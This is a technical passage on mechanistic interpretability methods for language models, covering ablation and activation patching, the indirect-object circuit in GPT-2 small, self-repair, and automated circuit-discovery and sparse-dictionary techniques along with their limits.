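A researcher ablates an attention head by overwriting its output during a run and letting the later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The researcher then compares the final logits with those of an unmodified run. Ablation doesn't change the weights, so later runs are unaffected.

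Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros to test what happens when the head adds nothing to the residual stream. However, zero is not a neutral value. *Interpretability in the Wild* points out that later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so removing it disturbs them whatever the input.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so it tests whether the model needs the information that distinguishes this input from the others. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another input, usually chosen at random, to test whether it matters that the activation came from this input. The inserted value is one the head produces in practice, but the result from a single replacement is noisy, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues,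 2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts.

The three methods can give very different results. If a component outputs 10 on every input and later layers depend on that value, zero ablation may severely impair the model, while mean ablation and resampling change nothing. Suppose instead that a component outputs +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, and that both are equally common. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, which the component never produces, and later layers lose the information about grammatical number. Resampling supplies the right value half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so the model may confidently choose the wrong verb form.

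### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a chosen input, so researchers can ask a more specific question than with ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it completes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

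Let $LD$ be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $LD$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it did nothing. Logit differences work better here than probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the rest of the model has already contributed. But a logit difference can also rise because the patch lowered the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

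Denoising restores clean activations in a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component's normal activation is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, uses noising by default and suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

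Patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and another about which country Joe Biden leads. A component that detects that the answer should be a country may be essential to the answer, but patching it will have no effect because it does the same thing in both runs.

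Patching results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Instead of swapping the subject, they can add random noise to its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the largest effects of patching MLP layers were two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it never normally reaches, and they recommend swapping the subject.

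### Redundant and jointly necessary components

Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the logit difference is 4 when the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In an OR circuit, either component is enough for the right answer, while an AND circuit requires both. The table shows how much the logit difference falls from 4 under noising and rises from 0 under denoising.

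| Circuit | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who noised the components of the OR circuit one at a time would find no effect and might conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole answer. In the AND circuit, the separate losses add up to 8, twice the maximum possible loss. So one can't treat a component's ablation effect as its share of the answer. Denoising one component at a time has an effect in the OR circuit but not in the AND circuit, so a researcher who runs only one of the two tests will miss one kind of structure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both kinds occur in transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND, and a pair of redundant heads behaves like an OR.

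A component that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on earlier components. In another of their examples, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but the neuron still depends on the head, because its restored activation comes from a run in which the head copied "Nobel". Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising also finds the head and the two words it depends on.

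Ordinary patching also doesn't show how two components are connected. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B merely amplifies the result. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing what A sends to one chosen target and leaving what A sends elsewhere unchanged.

### The indirect-object circuit in full

In 2022 Wang and colleagues used most of these tools to find the circuit that picks "Mary" over the repeated name "John" in the sentence about the drink, and researchers still test new methods on it. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the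 repeated one. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. A name repeats in every one of the original sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that some name repeats, which the model needs for the task.

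They then searched backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the logits picked out three heads that raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. They repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence those heads, and so on. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
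| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by using the output of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Move names when the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

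Path patching showed that these heads matter, but Wang and colleagues needed other evidence to assign their roles. They first found that the Name Mover Heads' attention to the right name averaged 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They then used the weights to compute what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. This test doesn't depend on the sentences about John and Mary, so it is good evidence that the heads copy names in general.

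Wang and colleagues tested the S-Inhibition Heads more stringently. Disturbing these heads made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John", as the account predicts. The researchers conjectured that the S-Inhibition Heads transmit both the repeated name and its position, and built sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. Patching in S-Inhibition outputs with the wrong position reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. The wrong name reduced it to 1.77, and both together reduced it to −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The two signals contribute roughly additively, and position contributes more.

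The evidence for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads is weaker. It rests largely on where these heads attend, and Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks for lack of time. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated patterns, but that role was a poor guide to their role in this task, where their output indicates a position. The study doesn't explain how it does this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

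Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria, one of which was faithfulness. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside a circuit $C$ is ablated, and let $M$ be the whole model. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For this circuit the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit one half of an OR. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same heads $K$ are removed from both:

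$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

Even counting only whole heads, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. The circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09. By coincidence, this gap is also 87% of the original logit difference, though here the percentage measures failure. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could explain them.

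Minimality requires every head $v$ to make a difference once some other set of heads $K$ is gone:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large for some } K$$

The clause about $K$ is included because removing one of several redundant heads may have no effect until the others are also removed. Every head passed, but the smallest contributions were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

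A comparison with a smaller circuit shows that faithfulness alone establishes little. The smaller circuit had 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, because it left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, so it was preferable on both size and faithfulness. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the model and the small circuit, the model kept working much better. Leaving out the negative heads may partly explain the small circuit's good score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of a model's performance if it omits some helpful heads along with all the harmful ones.

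The MLP layers are another gap. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time, and the model still did well except when they removed the first. When they removed all the later MLP layers together, the model could no longer do the task. As in the OR circuit, the single removals were not evidence that these layers are irrelevant.

The account did help Wang and colleagues predict failures. If the model's answer is the name that isn't repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning "John" a third time instead had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

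### Later studies of the same circuit

Other researchers have since confirmed parts of the account and narrowed its scope. Zhang and Nanda tried to find the circuit again by patching single heads. They detected one or none of the three Name Mover Heads, depending on the corruption and the metric, but every head they detected belonged to the original circuit. They concluded that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

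*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several other results. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs, which the average of 87% does not reveal. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found consistent circuits for the task in Pythia models of different sizes. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families. So the algorithm seems fairly stable across models, but a single list of heads is probably an average over prompts that the model handles somewhat differently.

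Wang and colleagues had also done a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the logits do not attend to the two names. GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models when they studied it, and the gap has grown since.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found every copy of the Name Mover Heads, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to raise the logit of the right name. They chose the eight most influential of these heads that didn't belong to another class. Only four closely resembled Name Mover Heads before the ablation.

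Researchers call this self-repair. To measure it, they compare the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation with the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which is the head's own term in the sum that makes up the logit:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

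McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner plays. They expected ablating a layer to reduce the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the reduction was smaller. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But this model's training didn't use dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

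Part of the 70% came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. Another part came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token and did so less after the ablation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The drop is small because the later layer no longer subtracts 0.7, not because another component has taken over the head's function.

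Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation than before. Some of it is a by-product of normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the logits are computed. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ as the size before and after the ablation, the change in the logit is

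$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the residual stream by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is less than half the 0.5 drop expected without rescaling, though no other component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

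They also found that the backup heads move names on more general text, without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads behave on Wang and colleagues' templates and may be a misleading name for their role. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally receive, the backup heads started moving names. One explanation is that many heads can do the task, and the first to do it also removes the signal that triggers the others. If that head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. This probably doesn't hold for every kind of head, because other heads don't seem to compensate when induction heads or previous-token heads are ablated.

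A small ablation effect is thus weak evidence that a component does little. Another component may have compensated for its removal, or a later layer may have stopped counteracting its output. McGrath and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to withstand the ablation of important components. The problem is less serious for finding a circuit than for measuring what each head contributes. Self-repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones still tend to stand out. Errors are more likely with borderline heads.

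### Lesions, songbirds and a microprocessor

Large effects are hard to interpret too. Hu and colleagues discuss zebra finches that lost their song when a brain region was suddenly silenced but regained it after permanent damage. Other experiments show how complete such recovery can be. In *The Song Must Go On*, researchers cut through a song nucleus called HVC on both sides of the brain in five adult males. Their song became slower and more variable, but these changes disappeared as the birds recovered. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. This disrupted song for 30 to 90 days, after which the birds could sing much as before, although some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal. The recovered song must therefore have come from a somewhat different pattern of activity.

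Ablating a component is more like suddenly silencing a brain region than permanently damaging it, because the weights are fixed and the network can't relearn. If performance drops sharply, this may be partly because later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Ablating a component and then continuing training to see whether the behaviour returns would be closer to a lesion study. That would test whether the network can learn to do without the component, rather than what the component does now.

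The OR circuit also has a biological counterpart. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two structures in the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one have only temporary difficulties, but those that lose both have lasting ones.

An experimenter can find every necessary part of a system and still not know what the parts do. Jonas and Kording illustrate this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to an engineered chip, the MOS 6502. The chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a near-identical one ran Atari's video game console. A simulation of the 6502 gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours.

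Suppose that removing one transistor stops one game and leaves the other two running. The transistor is causally relevant to that game and, on this evidence, to no other, but calling it the transistor for that game would be a mistake. It may be a switch in a circuit that adds two numbers, an operation that the other games happen not to need in the same way. Testing a fourth game might show that the apparent specialisation came from the choice of games. Similarly, a head could be misdescribed as being for names because researchers have tested it only on sentences about people.

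*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* tells the story of a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that every computer with a faulty display has a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for a working display, but she has learned nothing about how it produces a picture.

### What a set of interventions supports

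*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often describe a patched set of components as "the" mechanism for a behaviour when they have only shown that intervening on it shifts the model's average output. Such a result identifies one way of controlling the behaviour, but other sets of components might work just as well. A component was necessary on a particular input if the output would have been different without it, and this depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In the OR circuit, A is necessary if B is held off and unnecessary if B is left on. Running both noising and denoising helps, but the researcher still has to state which case the claim is about.

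If noising a head breaks a behaviour and denoising it restores the behaviour, across several kinds of corrupted prompt, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the head carries information the model uses to tell those prompts apart. Path patching can also show where that information goes next. Determining what the head does with the information requires more evidence, such as the copying test for the Name Mover Heads or the reversed signals for the S-Inhibition Heads. Results from patching a single direction inside a component are harder to interpret, because researchers disagree about whether it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

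Negative results support much weaker conclusions than positive ones. When noising a head doesn't change the output, another component may be substituting for it, or the two prompts may not differ in what the head responds to. Ablating several components together and trying other prompts can rule out some of these possibilities, but never all of them in a network of realistic size. This matters most when the search for components is automated. McGrath and colleagues, who began their work because they wanted to automate ablation studies, point out that a program that ranks components by the effect of removing them is using a measure that doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes.

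## How search methods build in a preference for simplicity

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by running patching experiments and inspecting the results by hand. Other researchers have since written programs that automate much of this work, or that replace heads and neurons with units that are easier to interpret. Every such program's objective includes making something small, such as the number of edges in a circuit or the number of active features. A small result is therefore weak evidence that the network is simple, because the program was designed to produce one. To judge the result, readers need to know what the program minimised, what it had to preserve, and which settings the researchers chose.

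### Pruning edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which treats a model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge $w \to v$ carries the output of $w$ to a later component $v$. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. To remove an edge, ACDC gives $v$ the output that $w$ produces on a corrupted prompt, while everything else in the current circuit still runs on the clean prompt.

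The search goes as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph $G$ as the circuit $H$, and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, remove one incoming edge temporarily.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the whole model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.
4. Leave the edge out for good if the removal increased the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise put it back.
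5. Repeat for every incoming edge of every node.

The test in step 4 is

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{w\to v\})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

ACDC thus reduces the number of edges while keeping the damage from each removal below a threshold, $\tau$. It never reconsiders an edge it has removed, and $\tau$ doesn't limit the total damage. Conmy and colleagues' results on a small four-layer model show how much the threshold matters. The model's task was to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and other researchers had already proposed a circuit for this task by hand.

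| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Proposed by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC removed 1,343 edges. The threshold would have allowed a total divergence of almost 128, so most removals must have added very little divergence. Together, however, they left a circuit that, on average, gives the correct name a lower logit than the wrong one. This circuit closely resembles the one proposed by hand, which does about equally badly. The researchers who proposed it by hand lacked the software to test it edge by edge. Although neither circuit performs the task, the resemblance shows that ACDC can reproduce a human researcher's judgement about which edges matter most.

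On the indirect-object task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found a circuit of nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. With a threshold of 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and recovered some of the Negative Name Mover Heads, as well as several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When Conmy and colleagues set ACDC to maximise the logit difference instead of matching the model's predictions, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing them increases the logit difference. Some small circuits found this way had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model.

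The choice of ablation can matter as much as the threshold. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs. On language models, corrupted inputs usually worked better. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit can't tell which ablation will work better.

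ACDC also handles redundancy badly. In an OR circuit, where either input is enough to produce the output, it removes the first input it tests and keeps the other, which has then become necessary. The resulting circuit therefore includes only one of the network's two causes, and which one depends on the order of testing.

The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look better than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish tests that keep only the selected edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The looser test measures a larger circuit than the one reported, and it raised the apparent accuracy of their ACDC circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

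### Scoring edges with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

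where $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to $v$. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, show why this assumption causes trouble and propose a remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $z$ and $z'$:

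$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big)$$

Suppose the loss is $\max(0,\,1-a)$, where the activation $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the loss is flat around $a=2$, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. If $a$ rises evenly as the blend moves toward the clean prompt, its values at five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1 at the first two values and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −2, gives a score of 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps.

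Researchers must choose how many edges to include in a circuit, because the scores don't determine this. Hanna and colleagues set the number of edges in advance, from 30 to 2,000, picked edges greedily by absolute score, and then measured faithfulness. They looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges (roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) and recover at least 85% of its performance. Both thresholds are conventions, and a mechanism in GPT-2 need not meet them.

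EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and sometimes much more faithful. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP layer. But on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 80%. These approximate searches take less compute, but they can make a behaviour look more widely distributed than it is because they need more edges to reach the same faithfulness.

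### Learning which parts to keep

A third approach gives each part of the network a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the part keeps its clean activation, at 0 it gets the corrupted one, and in between it gets a mixture. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks, but not the model's weights, to minimise roughly

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

and the program finally rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The setting $\lambda$ works as a price. A part stays in the circuit if it reduces the divergence by more than it costs to keep. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, and tried prices from 0.01 to 250. Edge Pruning puts the masks on edges instead of components. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), this gives more faithful circuits but requires changes to the model's architecture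 and more memory.

Because a mask search adjusts all components together, it can in principle keep a pair that matters only jointly. But it can apparently also assemble a useful subset from parts that never worked together. Conmy and colleagues ran their searches on networks with scrambled weights, where there was no real mechanism to find. All the methods matched the original model's predictions less well than on the trained network, but Subnetwork Probing still made some progress, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. Researchers who report a small circuit should therefore also report what the same search finds in a scrambled network.

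Neither approach is clearly better at recovering circuits that people had already found. Conmy and colleagues scored both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 and Subnetwork Probing 0.82. On a year-completion task, ACDC scored 0.85 when it matched the model's predictions but 0.46 when it optimised the task score, while Subnetwork Probing stayed at 0.81.

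### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

People often describe the output of these searches as "minimal" circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four meanings of the word, in order of increasing strength:

- A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and has at least one part whose removal breaks it.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks it.
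- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any set of parts breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is as small as any faithful circuit in the network.

They illustrate the differences with a toy network that takes two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has six components and combines their outputs with XOR (written $\oplus$), which returns yes when an odd number of its inputs are yes:

| Component | Output |
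|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$, $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$, $v_5$ | $x_1\oplus x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | always no |

Equal terms cancel under XOR, so the whole network returns $x_2$. The component $v_1$ alone also returns $x_2$ and is the smallest faithful circuit. Together, $v_2$ and $v_4$ return $x_2$, but neither does alone, so the pair is subset-minimal even though a smaller circuit exists.

A greedy search on this network can remove $v_6$ but nothing else. Removing $v_2$ alone, for example, leaves nothing to cancel $v_3$. The search stops at five components whatever order it uses, and repeated passes remove no more. Each of the five is necessary in the sense that it can't be removed alone, but the computation doesn't need five parts.

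Greedy search would do better if adding parts to a faithful circuit always left it faithful, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Then, if removing one part broke a circuit, removing that part along with others would break it too, so every locally minimal circuit would be subset-minimal. The toy network lacks this property, because $v_1$ is faithful alone but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not. Real circuits with negative heads probably lack it too, since adding such a head without its counterparts can make a faithful circuit unfaithful.

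Checking every subset instead is impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether faster methods are possible. One problem they considered is deciding whether an MLP has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. They proved that this problem and many of its variants are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Many of the variants are also hard to approximate, so a fast method can't in general guarantee that a circuit is, say, at most twice as large as necessary.

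These are worst-case results about MLPs, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the failures of existing search methods suggest otherwise, but those failures could have other causes, such as poor metrics. The proofs do establish that a researcher needs to know some special fact about the network before claiming to have found its smallest circuit.

Weaker guarantees require far fewer tests. One method puts the components in any order and considers the circuits made of the first one, the first two, and so on. The empty circuit fails and the whole network succeeds, so somewhere in the sequence adding one component turns failure into success. Binary search finds such a point in about 15 tests for 32,000 edges. The resulting circuit is quasi-minimal, with one component known to be critical and possibly thousands that are superfluous. Hadad and colleagues show that one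 greedy pass takes a number of tests proportional to the number of edges, and that guaranteeing local minimality can take a number proportional to its square, or about a billion for 32,000 edges.

### Dictionaries of sparse features

All of these searches take the network's components as given. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit with few neurons may still be hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders replace them with new units. They rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of directions $v_i$, called features, from a large dictionary:

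$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is how active feature $i$ is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A standard training loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. Researchers choose $\lambda$ and the size of the dictionary, so the typical number of active features is largely their decision.

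The second term only approximates a count of active features, because it penalizes strong activity more than weak activity. Suppose a single feature should have the value 10. The loss is then $(10-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=10-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, the autoencoder gives 9. The penalty, rather than anything in the network, causes this systematic underestimate.

Having few active features isn't the same as having a short description, either. To describe one activation vector, one must say which features are active and how strongly. With $k$ active features, a dictionary of size $D$ and $b$ bits of precision, a simple code needs

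$$k\,(\log_2 D+b)\ \text{bits}$$

A vector of 512 numbers at 8 bits each takes 4,096 bits. Describing it with a dictionary of 32,768 features, 60 of them active, takes 60 × (15 + 8) = 1,380 bits. If a dictionary of about a million features reconstructs the vector equally well with only 50 active, the description takes 50 × (20 + 8) = 1,400 bits. The larger dictionary gives a sparser but slightly longer description, because identifying each active feature takes 20 bits instead of 15. The dictionary itself must also be described, but its length matters less the more data it is used to describe.

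In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed using this kind of count to choose among autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well, favoring the one that allows the shortest description. This criterion disfavors very small dictionaries, which need many active features, and very large ones, which may split a useful feature into many narrow ones. It gives researchers a principled way to set the dictionary size, but they still have to decide how much reconstruction error to accept, and the shortest description isn't necessarily one that people can understand.

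Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of search in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They took dictionaries for the layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients and kept the features and connections whose effects exceeded chosen thresholds. On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of each model's performance.

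The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the nodes are error terms, each a whole uninterpreted vector, and removing those in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail were also much less faithful. To keep the number of features manageable, they set the threshold so that the circuits recovered just over 20% of performance, which left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Their account, in which some features detect whether the subject is plural and others carry this information past an intervening clause, is plausible but covers only about a fifth of the effect.

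### Decomposing the weights

Autoencoders describe activations, whereas a mechanism also includes the operations that produce them. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed decomposing a network's weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each the size of the full set of weights $\theta$, that satisfy three criteria:

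- They are faithful if they add up to the original weights, $\theta\approx\sum_c P_c$.
- They are minimal if the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- They are simple if each uses as little of the network's machinery as possible, which the method measures by the rank of its matrices.

A rank-one matrix reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction, so a 512 × 512 matrix of rank one can be written with 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. Simplicity can conflict with the other two criteria, faithfulness and using few components per input. A single component equal to the whole network would be perfectly faithful and the only one active, but it would not be simple. Splitting every matrix into thousands of pieces would make each piece simple, but each input would then need many of them. Researchers choose how much each criterion counts, which influences how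 large a "mechanism" turns out to be.

ACDC and autoencoders have no counterpart to the faithfulness criterion, which requires the components to add up to the weights. This requirement should prevent a large unexplained remainder like the one in the feature circuits. Braun and colleagues recovered the expected mechanisms in toy models with known structure, but their method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A successor from some of the same researchers, stochastic parameter decomposition (2025), uses only rank-one pieces of single matrices. It learns how important each piece is on each input, then tests the decomposition by removing random amounts of the pieces it rates unimportant. It is more robust than the earlier method, but was still demonstrated mainly on small models.

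### Simplicity as the length of a proof

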